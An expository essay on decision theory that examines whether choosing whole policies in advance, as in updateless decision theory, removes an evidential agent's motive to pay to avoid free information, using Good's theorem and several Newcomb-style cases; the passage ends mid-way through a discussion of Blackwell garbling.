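# Free Information and Updateless Choice: Whether Choosing Whole Policies in Advance Removes the Motive to Avoid Evidence

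## Free information, acts and policies

In decision theory, free information is an observation that takes no money, time or opportunity from an agent and does not itself change what any act would yield. Under evidential decision theory, one of the two leading accounts of rational choice, an agent will sometimes turn free information down, or even pay to avoid it, because the agent expects to do worse with the information. This is puzzling, since it seems the agent could always act on the information if it is useful and ignore it otherwise. One answer is that the problem comes from choosing afresh after each observation. If the agent instead chooses a whole policy in advance, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make, then ignoring the information is one of its options, and looking should do no harm. Whether that answer works depends on exactly what standard decision theory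 proves about free information, and from which assumptions.

### Credence, expected utility and learning

Decision theorists describe an agent by its credences and its utilities. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences obey the laws of probability. A utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent takes each outcome to be.

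The philosophers Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a bet that earns $1 if the racehorse Red Rum wins and loses $1 if he does not. If an agent has credence 0.55 that Red Rum will win, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility, betting has an expected utility of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.10. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the agent bets.

Now let a tipster offer a forecast. The agent thinks a forecast of a win and a forecast of a loss equally likely. It also thinks the horse has a 0.8 chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 0.3 chance if the tipster forecasts a loss (the average is the 0.55 it started with). An agent that learns by conditionalization moves, on hearing the forecast, to the credence it already had conditional on that forecast. In symbols, after learning p its new credence in any proposition h is

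Cr(h | p) = Cr(h and p) / Cr(p).

So a forecast of a win takes the agent from 0.55 to 0.8, and a forecast of a loss takes it to 0.3.

Information such as a forecast is free in this setting only if it requires no fee, takes no time to read and causes no missed opportunities. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a more exact criterion, under which an experiment has negligible cost if neither performing it nor its result changes the utility of any outcome in the decisions ahead. A medical test whose result would distress the patient for weeks does not meet this criterion, even if the clinic charges nothing.

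Looking may change what the agent believes, but it must also leave everything else that matters to the choice unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, borrows an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Pruss (2026) likewise distinguishes finding something out from making something happen, such as an extra coin toss, and then finding out about that.

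### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof that free information cannot hurt in a three-page note of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer was challenging the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot, and both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the second. Good replied that the better-informed choice has at least as high an expected utility. Others had already reached the result, or something close to it. Frank Ramsey did so in a two-page manuscript of the 1920s that Skyrms found in the Ramsey archives in 1986, Janina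 Hosiasson in a paper of 1931, and L. J. Savage in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

By Good's theorem, an agent that can make a free observation before choosing never lowers its expected utility by looking. Looking raises its expected utility unless a single act is best whatever the agent observes.

The proof compares two sums. Write u(a, h) for the utility of act a in state h, and let p range over the possible observations. An agent that does not look picks the one act with the highest expected utility:

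Value of not looking = maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) u(a, h) = maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(h and p) u(a, h).

The second expression only splits each state according to the observation that would go with it. An agent that looks will pick, after each observation, the act that is best by its new credences. Before looking, it weights each of these results by the probability of the observation:

Value of looking = Σₚ Cr(p) maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h | p) u(a, h) = Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) u(a, h).

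The two expressions now differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over p. Let a* be the best single act, the one an agent would choose without looking. For each observation p, the best act given p does at least as well as a* given p, because a* was among the candidates. Summing over all observations gives the theorem that the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state of the country. If it picks the best regime for each state, total income cannot be lower than under the best uniform regime.

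In the Red Rum case, an agent that listens to the tip bets if the forecast is a win, when the bet is worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.60, and declines if the forecast is a loss, when the bet would be worth −0.40. Listening is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30, compared with 0.10 for betting without the tip. If the horse had a 0.6 chance of winning even after a forecast of a loss, the agent would bet either way, and the tip would neither help nor harm. All this holds only in expectation, since the tipster may be wrong and the agent may lose a dollar it would otherwise have kept.

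### What the proof assumes

Good's reasoning is valid, so any case in which an agent rightly prefers not to look must break one of the assumptions behind it.

One assumption is that the possible observations form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will be true and the agent learns which. Ye illustrates how this can fail with a clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, 1 to 4. The face is unmarked, and from a distance the agent can tell only that the hand is at its true position or at one of the two next to it. The agent may bet that the position is even or that it is odd, and each bet gains 40 cents if right and loses 60 cents if wrong. Without looking, the agent gives each bet a one-half chance of winning and declines both. Suppose it looks and the hand is at 1. It can rule out only 3, and two of the three remaining positions are even, so it bets on even and loses.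 Wherever the hand is, the agent bets the wrong way after looking. It can foresee this sure loss, which arises because the evidence sets overlap and the agent cannot tell which one it has received. Ahmed and Salow grant that philosophers dispute whether evidence can be opaque in this way to the person who has it. Either way, the problem is not specific to evidential decision theory.

The agent must also maximize expected utility. Lara Buchak's rival risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, and Ye shows such an agent refusing a free test. Three states have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and another pays −1, 4 and 0. With a suitable degree of caution, the agent values the first lottery at about 0.28 and the second at about 0.14, so it would choose the first. A free test would reveal whether the third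 state holds. If it does, both lotteries pay nothing. Otherwise, the agent's valuations become about 1.11 and 1.22, and it switches to the second lottery. Taking the test is therefore equivalent to choosing the second lottery, which the agent values less before the test.

Skyrms points out a further assumption, that the agent is certain it will conditionalize on what it learns and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. A prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has good reason not to look. So does a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available.

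The last assumption is that the states do not depend on the act of looking or on the act the agent goes on to choose. The proof relies on this when it multiplies the utility of every act by the same credence Cr(h) and uses the same states and acts before and after the observation. Savage's decision theory, in which Good worked, builds in this independence. But an act can be evidence for a state without influencing it, and decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of dependence should matter to the agent's choice.

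### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent cannot now change what the boxes contain.

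| | The predictor foresaw one box | The predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by expected utility conditional on the option being taken. Richard Jeffrey gave it its classic form in 1965. Its formula weights each state S by the probability of that state given the act A:

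V(A) = Σ Pr(S | A) U(A and S).

For an agent that takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99. For an agent that takes both, it is there with probability 0.01. With dollars for utilities, the sums are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

An evidential agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by the outcomes they can be expected to cause. There are several versions. In the simplest, the states K are the facts that bear on the outcome and lie outside the agent's control, and each of them keeps the same weight whatever the act:

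U(A) = Σ Pr(K) U(A and K).

(Skyrms's own formula adds an average over chancy consequences, and another version, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, uses the probability of what would happen if the agent were to do A. They agree in this case.) Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, so a causal agent takes both.

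Taking one box can be called a symptomatic act, meaning that it is evidence about a state of the world it does not cause. Evidential theorists count that evidence in favour of the act, whereas causal theorists regard it as good news but not as a reason to act. Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, charged that evidential decision theory (EDT) "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept the charge but reject his use of Newcomb's problem to support it, since other theories also favour taking one box.

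A causal agent uses one set of weights, Pr(K), for all its acts, as Good's proof does. An evidential agent's weights change with the act. Skyrms notes that the theorem then fails, so such an agent may refuse a free look into the opaque box. Wolfgang Schwarz adds that EDT also fits Savage's framework, provided that the states in a properly formulated problem are probabilistically independent of the acts. "The million is in the box" is not such a state, so for the evidential theorist, Good's proof does not apply to Newcomb's problem as it is usually described.

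### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Both formulas, as they stand, rank single acts, but they can also rank policies. Ye's example is an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Without a weather forecast, it has two plans, to bring the umbrella or to leave it. With a forecast it has four, because it can also follow the forecast or do the opposite. In general, n acts and m possible observations give n to the power m policies. A policy responds to what the agent observes, not directly to the state of the world. "Bring the umbrella if the forecast is rain" is therefore a policy, but "bring it if it will rain" is one only if the forecast never errs.

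The Red Rum bet with the free tip also has four policies. Their expected utilities, worked out before the tipster speaks, are these:

| After a forecast of a win | After a forecast of a loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Bet | 0.10 |
| Bet | Decline | 0.30 |
| Decline | Bet | −0.20 |
| Decline | Decline | 0 |

The top and bottom rows show ignoring policies, which assign the same act to every observation. Their values equal those of betting and declining without the tip, and the policy-based defence of free information relies on this equality.

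The probabilities and values that an agent has before any of the observations in question make up its prior standpoint. An updating agent chooses each act by the probabilities it holds after its latest observation. An updateless agent works out which policy is best from its prior standpoint and carries that policy out, whatever it has since observed. In their evidential forms, with E for expected value, U for utility and o for the observation, the two procedures are:

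Updating: choose the act a that maximizes E[U | a, o].

Updateless: choose the policy π that maximizes E[U | π], then do π(o).

The second procedure is policy-level EDT, evidential decision theory applied once, from the prior standpoint, to whole policies.

Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses what it observes. In the Red Rum case its best policy is to bet after a forecast of a win and decline after a forecast of a loss, exactly as an updating agent would. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an online reference entry, says that the two methods yield the same policies in normal problems but can differ in problems like Newcomb's. They can differ because someone else's prediction can make the payoff depend on what the agent would have done had it observed something different. An updating agent ignores the observations it might have made once it has made another, while an updateless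 agent keeps giving them the weight they had at the start.

### The origin of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory took shape in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. In March of that year, Nesov (2009) described a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100.

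In August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a procedure under which the agent pays. Wei Dai framed the problem as designing an AI that must choose which output to return, given its source code and a string of inputs. The procedure includes no explicit Bayesian updating. The agent considers how each possible output would affect all the possible worlds it cares about, and picks the output with the best total. Wei Dai also showed that updating reappears where the problem calls for it. An agent predicting the colours of balls drawn in turn from an urn of five red and five white gives red a probability of 0.5 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second, because the highest-scoring rule prescribes those probabilities.

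The first version chose an output separately for each observation, and in February 2010 Wei Dai replaced it with a choice among whole policies. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the change with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and picks $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if its pick differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses act by act may settle on $10 if it expects that it would have picked $10 in the other case. An agent that compares whole policies sees that picking $20 either way is best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, formalizes the revised procedure as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before using any input, then looks up the best mapping's output for the input it receives.

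Independently of that discussion, Meacham (2010) proposed a similar theory in academic philosophy. Under his "cohesive decision theory", presented in *Binding and Its Consequences*, an agent performs the act that belongs to the strategy with the highest expected utility by its initial credences and utilities. Meacham's 2009 draft is dated May, about three months before Wei Dai's post. The theory has an evidential and a causal version. Meacham designed it for agents who would gain from binding themselves to a plan but cannot do so; they should choose the acts they would have bound themselves to. What the agent has learned can still affect its choice, because a strategy assigns acts to situations, which include the agent's current credences. Some critics objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. Meacham replied that this objection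 begs the question if "reasonable" just means whatever standard decision theory prescribes. He left open what the initial credences are. They could be the first the agent ever had, but he found that choice arbitrary and preferred the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence.

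## Why an evidential agent that updates pays not to look

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Looking costs nothing and does not change the contents. The predictor knew about this offer and is equally reliable with agents who look and agents who do not. Skyrms noted that an evidential agent may refuse this free look. Such an agent would even pay a large sum to keep the box closed.

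### What a look is worth

An evidential agent that looks in the opaque box will then take both boxes, whatever it sees. Once it knows the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own later choices and treats them as fixed when it plans. A sophisticated evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks and one box if it does not, and that the predictor has probably foreseen its choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, looking is worth $11,000, the value of two-boxing in the original problem, and not looking is worth $990,000, the value of one-boxing. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. Wells calls this case Viewcomb in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* and assumes a predictor who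 is right 90% of the time, which lowers the maximum to $799,000. A causal agent would pay nothing, since it takes both boxes whether or not it looks.

An agent that reliably looked and then took one box anyway would do better still, because it would almost always find the million and would pay no fee. But the evidential agent cannot trust itself to do this. Once it knew the contents, it would choose by its new credences, and by those credences taking one box would mean giving up $1,000 for nothing.

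### Where Good's proof breaks down

The part of Good's proof that compares acts after each observation still holds here, since taking both boxes is better whatever the agent sees. The proof fails when the agent adds up the two cases, because that step requires the states to be independent of the agent's acts. If the agent had a single credence that the million is in the box, looking and then taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more than not looking and taking one. But an evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence about the contents, so its credence that the million is there is 0.01 given the first plan and 0.99 given the second.

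Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes the failure in terms of what the agent expects to believe later. If an agent learns by conditionalization, its present credence in a proposition equals the average of its possible later credences, weighted by the probability of each. Conditional credences do not have this property. Suppose the agent is now 50% confident that the million is there and 99% confident of it conditional on taking one box. After looking, its credence conditional on taking one box will be 1 if it has seen the million and 0 if it has not, which averages 0.5, below its present 0.99. EDT ranks acts using conditional credences, so the agent can know now that it will rank them differently later, whatever it learns.

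The evidence an agent avoids can also come from its own deliberation. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells explored a defence of EDT in which an agent that notices what it is about to choose learns enough that its act is no longer evidence about the box's contents, and so it takes both boxes. Skyrms replied that even if deliberation had this effect, an evidential agent might refuse to use the new information, for the same reason that it refuses to look.

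### Paying to restrain a later self

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters first tell the agent that they will reveal whether the opaque box contains the million unless it pays them $1. Later the agent chooses one box or two. The predictor reliably predicts both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take. An agent that knows it will follow EDT at both times pays the dollar.

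On their reading, the agent pays to stop its later self from taking both boxes, which it now regards as the worse choice, and not just to be spared bad news. It would rather keep the dollar and commit its later self to taking one box no matter what, but it can't, so paying the fee is a sensible second best. They therefore find the case less troublesome for EDT than one in which an agent pays to avoid bad news that no later decision depends on.

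Still, the conflict is odd, because the two selves want the same thing and the later one has only gained information. Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent should never be in this position. He proposes Weak Desire Reflection, the principle that learning by conditionalization should never by itself make an option's present desirability differ from its expected future desirability. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your values but has since learned more. She may advise you what to do but may not tell you what she knows. He argues that you should take her advice, and that your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend. CDT satisfies the principle in Newcomb's problem because new information can change only the agent's unconditional credences about the contents, and these do have the averaging property.

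A convinced evidentialist has a reason to resist the analogy. A friend who had looked into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. Anyone can predict that advice without hearing it, and one-boxers already act against it in the ordinary Newcomb problem. So the argument from the friend is unlikely to persuade anyone not already inclined to take both boxes. But it does show that an evidential agent cannot trust its later self's advice simply because that self knows more.

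### Evaluating acts and evaluating policies over time

One possible remedy is to have the agent judge whole policies instead of separate acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) works out what happens then. The agent acts, observes the result and acts again, for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state of the world, such as the contents of the box, may influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent has a probability distribution μ over hidden states, observations and its own acts. It must give every act a nonzero probability, because it can't condition on an act with probability zero.

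They found two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting. Under sequential action-evidential decision theory, the agent predicts its next observation from what has happened so far and from its next act. Write h for the history of acts and observations, a for the next act, e for the observation that follows and u(e) for the utility of that observation. The value of doing a and then following policy π is

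V_act(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V_act(h, a, e)].

The last term is the value of continuing with π from that point on, and it is zero after the final step.

Under sequential policy-evidential decision theory, the agent also uses everything it would do later under π as evidence about the next observation:

V_pol(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a, π from the next step on) × [u(e) + V_pol(h, a, e)].

Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between updating on "what I do next" and on "the kind of agent I am". Both theories also require the policy to be time-consistent, which means that after every possible history, π must assign the act with the highest value from there on.

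In their version of Newcomb with looking, the box is initially as likely to be full as empty, the act of looking is not in itself evidence either way, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The main policies have these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 |
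| Do not look, and take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Do not look, and take both boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 |

(An agent could also look and then take one box after one result and both boxes after the other. Either way of doing this is worth 500,500 on both theories.)

Neither the action-evidential agent nor the policy-evidential agent looks, but the policy-evidential agent would pay more to avoid looking. When deciding whether to look, an action-evidential agent ignores what its later choice would reveal about the box. It therefore expects to find the million half the time, so it values looking and then taking both boxes at $501,000 and would pay up to $489,000 not to look. A policy-evidential agent counts its later two-boxing as evidence that the box is empty, so it would pay up to $979,000, as calculated for the sophisticated agent.

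In the top row of the table, looking and then taking one box is worth 990,000 by the policy-evidential measure, the same as not looking. The agent recognizes this value but cannot adopt the policy, because it would prefer both boxes whatever it saw. After seeing the million, it would value taking both boxes at 1,001,000 and taking one at 1,000,000. After seeing an empty box, the values would be 1,000 and 0. The policy is therefore not time-consistent. The only time-consistent policy that includes looking is to take both boxes afterwards, which is worth 11,000.

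So an agent can evaluate whole policies and still pay to avoid free information. The policy-evidential agent re-evaluates policies after each observation, using what it has learned, and it rules out in advance any policy it would later abandon. To avoid the fee, it would have to evaluate policies only once, as policy-level EDT does.

Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Histories with rain are less probable conditional on such a policy. But if it did rain, the improbable act would usually not be the best one, so the time-consistency requirement excludes most such policies. An agent that evaluates policies only once would need some other reason to reject them.

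Everitt and colleagues found only one sequential version of CDT, because a causal agent does not treat its future acts as evidence. It values looking and not looking equally and takes both boxes. In their view, the winning approach is to be indifferent to looking and then take one box, but none of the three theories leads an agent to do that.

### Do evidential agents end up poorer?

Evidentialists often defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer than two-boxers. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. If there were cases in which evidential agents foreseeably ended up poorer, the same argument could be used against evidentialists.

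Newcomb with looking is not quite such a case. Wells points out that evidential agents who pay to avoid looking still end up richer than causal agents, since they usually find the million. The agents who do best look and still take only one box. Wells and Arntzenius both call that behaviour insane, and neither thinks its profits show that it is rational. Wells compares it to a game in which an observer puts a million in the box for people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed players who leave the $1,000 behind get rich, but only because they had a better opportunity to begin with. This judgement also applies to updateless agents, who would look and still take only one box.

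In a different case, from Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game Mary, an evidential agent, must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, she would bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents a game. But before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. Whichever she hears, she prefers the Red Sox bet, because it wins $1 more or loses $1 less than the Yankees bet. So she bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. She would do better to ignore the announcements. Arntzenius argues that a causal agent keeps betting on the Yankees.

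In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) argued that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that an act affects the past. They also argued that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. Wells accepts that the example fails and explains why in terms of what Mary knows. Before the announcement, betting on the Red Sox looks worse, but EDT does not recommend it. After the announcement, EDT recommends it, and people who have heard the same announcement do better by betting on the Red Sox. Evidential agents look foolish only if one combines the recommendation from after the announcement with the average from before it.

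This answers the charge that EDT gives bad advice at some particular moment, but Mary would still pay beforehand to silence the predictor. Wells shows that a causal agent who understands her own reasoning would pay too, so the example does not separate the two theories. If she hears that she will lose, betting on the Yankees is best for her only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win. But if she expects to make that bet and lose, she must expect the Yankees to lose, so she cannot settle on it. She therefore also prefers not to hear the announcement. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the announcement depends partly on which bet she will make.

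### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells wanted a case in which every agent has the same opportunities and evidential agents still do worse. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and set a light. She turned the light on if the box held the check and she expected the agent to take it for free, and off if the box held the invoice and she expected the agent to buy it. In the other two cases, she tossed a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

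Paying $3,000 for a box that is available for free seems pointless, and without seeing the light an evidential agent agrees. Seeing the light changes its mind, whichever way the light is set. With a predictor who is 99% reliable, Wells calculates these evidential values, rounded and leaving out the $2,000 fee:

| What the agent has seen | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2,000 | 1,000 |
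| The light is on | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| The light is off | −3,700 | −3,900 |

If the light is on and the agent buys, the predictor probably expected it to buy, in which case she would have left the light on only if the box held the check. If the light is off and the agent takes the box for free, the predictor probably expected that, in which case she would have left the light off only if the box held the invoice. Either way, buying is the better news. Looking creates a connection here between the agent's act and the contents of the box, whereas in Newcomb's problem it removes one. Good's proof fails in both cases because the weight of each combination of state and observation depends on what the agent does.

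A sophisticated evidential agent sees that it will buy if it looks, with an expected loss of $2,000. It therefore prefers to pay the $2,000 fee not to look and then take the box for free, with an expected loss of $1,000. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and expects to gain $1,000. Since a fair coin filled the box for both agents, Wells concludes that the difference in their expected results reflects the quality of their decisions, and he rejects EDT.

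An evidentialist might reply that the agent loses only because it cannot bind itself. Wells acknowledges that looking at the light and then taking the box for free has the highest evidential value. If the agent could write both choices on a card and have a proxy carry them out, it would choose that plan and do as well as the causal agent. Wells responds that without a proxy the plan is not a real option, because the agent doubts it would follow through. The causal agent cannot bind itself either, yet it does well, so this inability cannot explain the difference in wealth. Wells adds that an evidential agent that could guarantee it would follow CDT in this case would, by its own theory, do so.

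This is a strong reply on behalf of CDT, but Wells assumes that an agent without a proxy will choose again at the second stage using its new credences. A third possibility is that the agent carries out its original plan, in which case it doesn't need a proxy. His argument counts against evidential agents that update and then choose afresh, but it counts against EDT itself only if rational agents must choose that way.

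Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, defends EDT on other grounds. He argues that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which the main claim is true. He derives four possible problems from Wells’s example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though the evidential agents typically have better opportunities. He also offers another case in which the two have equal opportunities and causal agents do worse. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, summarizes the central complaint as being about unequal starting points. At the first stage, one agent knows that it will later follow EDT and the other that it will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. A causal agent that expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would also pay the fee.

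Weatherson thinks this defence proves too much. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, evidentialists cannot use their greater wealth in that problem as an argument either. This seems right, so Ahmed's reply, at least as Weatherson presents it, protects EDT from Wells only by giving up one of the main arguments for EDT.

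Weatherson also constructs a case meant to avoid the complaint. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "Up" or "Down". A predictor who has foreseen the agent's strategy but not seen the coin hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, Up earns 40 if the guess is right and 400 if it is wrong, while Down earns nothing. After tails, Up earns 28 if the guess is right and 40 if it is wrong, while Down earns 44 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong. Everyone says Up after heads. After tails, an evidential agent says Down, because it can then expect 44, compared with 34 for saying Up. But the predictor can then tell from the word how the coin landed, so the agent earns 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. An agent following a causal theory defended by Dmitri Gallow says Up either way, which leaves the predictor guessing at random, and earns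 an average of 127.

With the same payoffs, the evidential agent does worse if it sees the coin. If it could not see how the coin had landed, it would say Up and expect 127, so it would pay up to 85 not to look. It would also pick Up for both outcomes if it chose a strategy before the toss. Weatherson concludes that arguments from wealth measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, whereas EDT and Gallow's theory rank the acts still available when the agent chooses. He does not conclude that EDT is false, and he leaves open whether such arguments can support theories that do not rank acts in that way.

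## Why free information cannot lower the value of the best policy

The policy-evidential agent that Everitt and colleagues describe values looking and then taking one box as highly as not looking, but it would abandon that policy once it saw the contents. An agent that chooses a policy once, from its prior standpoint, and then carries it out avoids this problem. For such an agent, there is a short argument that looking never lowers the value of the best policy. The argument assumes much less than Good's theorem does about how the agent learns and ranks its options, but to cover evidential decision theory (EDT) it needs an extra premise about looking itself.

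### A larger set of options

Suppose an agent must bet on heads or tails in the next toss of a possibly biased coin. Ahmed and Salow consider what changes if the agent can make its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. It now has four options: heads in either case, tails in either case, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. Betting on heads in either case is the same as betting on heads outright, and likewise for tails. So the agent has kept both old options and gained two new ones. However it ranks options, the best of the four cannot rank below the best of the original two.

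The mathematics behind this is very simple. If every member of a set X also belongs to a finite set Y, and V assigns a number to each member of Y, then

max V over X ≤ max V over Y,

because whichever member of X scores highest is in Y too.

To apply this to information, let M be a menu of acts, and let Q be a question whose possible answers exclude one another and cover every case. Let M^Q be the set of policies that assign an act in M to each answer. Ahmed and Salow represent an act by its payoff in each possible world. An act and the ignoring policy that repeats it for every answer have the same payoff in every world, so they count as the same option. M^Q therefore contains everything in M, and its best member is at least as good as the best member of M.

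They call the resulting principle Conditionality: a rational agent will let its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. "Depend" here includes choosing the same act for every answer, and the proof would fail without that case. The agent does not have to learn the answer, since it could program a computer to choose the bet according to what the coin is made of. But the answers must be mutually exclusive. Nobody can follow the rule "buy the car if it is Japanese, but not if it has four-wheel drive" when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is Japanese and has four-wheel drive.

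Unlike Good's theorem, Conditionality requires only that the agent's preferences can be represented by numbers. This means the agent must never strictly prefer each of two options to the other, and its weak preferences must be transitive. Most theories that allow extra caution about risk meet these conditions, even though Good's theorem fails for them. Ye points out that a similar argument works for theories that only sort options into permissible and impermissible ones, as long as an option permissible on a large menu stays permissible on every smaller menu that includes it.

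Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality takes two more assumptions from Ahmed and Salow. The first, Questions, is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question. The second, Equivalence, is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing in advance how the act will depend on it. They argue that the unmarked clock violates Questions and that some cautious preferences violate Equivalence.

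Equivalence also fails in Newcomb's problem with looking. An evidential agent that chooses after seeing the contents takes both boxes, whereas one that chooses in advance how its act will depend on the contents can choose to take only one. An updating agent that refuses to look expects that looking would leave it with a single policy, taking both boxes whatever it sees, and it thinks that policy is bad. It is therefore rejecting that one policy rather than a larger set of policies to choose from.

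Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it had updated on its observations, but an updating agent cannot always act as if it had selected a policy. The acts that an updating agent would choose after each possible observation together make up one policy, and an agent that selects policies can choose that policy. The best policy is therefore worth at least as much as updating when both are evaluated from the prior standpoint.

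### Better and worse information

Conditionality compares making an act depend on some information with not doing so. Ye wanted a principle that would also compare better information with worse. Suppose an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella can consult either a forecast that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time. There are four policies with either forecast, so counting policies does not reveal any difference. The difference is in how the agent would behave in each kind of weather.

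If the agent follows the 90% forecast, it carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days. No policy based on the 80% forecast can produce both of these probabilities, even if the agent randomizes. Let x be the probability that it carries the umbrella after a forecast of rain, and y the probability after a forecast of dry weather. It then carries the umbrella with probability 0.8x + 0.2y on wet days and 0.2x + 0.8y on dry days. These probabilities differ by 0.6(x − y), which is never more than 0.6, while following the 90% forecast produces a difference of 0.8.

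An agent with the 90% forecast, however, can reproduce the results of following the 80% forecast by acting against its own forecast with probability 1/8. It then takes the umbrella with probability 7/8 after a forecast of rain and 1/8 after a forecast of dry weather. As a result, it carries the umbrella with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry days.

Suppose that taking the umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry day is worth 1, and that the wrong choice is worth 0. Following the 90% forecast then has an expected value of 0.9, and following the 80% forecast has an expected value of 0.8. If rain is as likely as not, an agent with no forecast can expect only 0.5.

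Ye generalizes this with an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. An experiment, in this sense, gives each possible outcome e a probability σ(e | w) in each state of the world w. Experiment 2 is a garbling of experiment 1 if someone who saw only the outcome of experiment 1 could imitate experiment 2 by adding noise. In symbols, there must be a rule g such that, in every state w,

σ₂(e₂ | w) = Σ g(e₂ | e₁) σ₁(e₁ | w),

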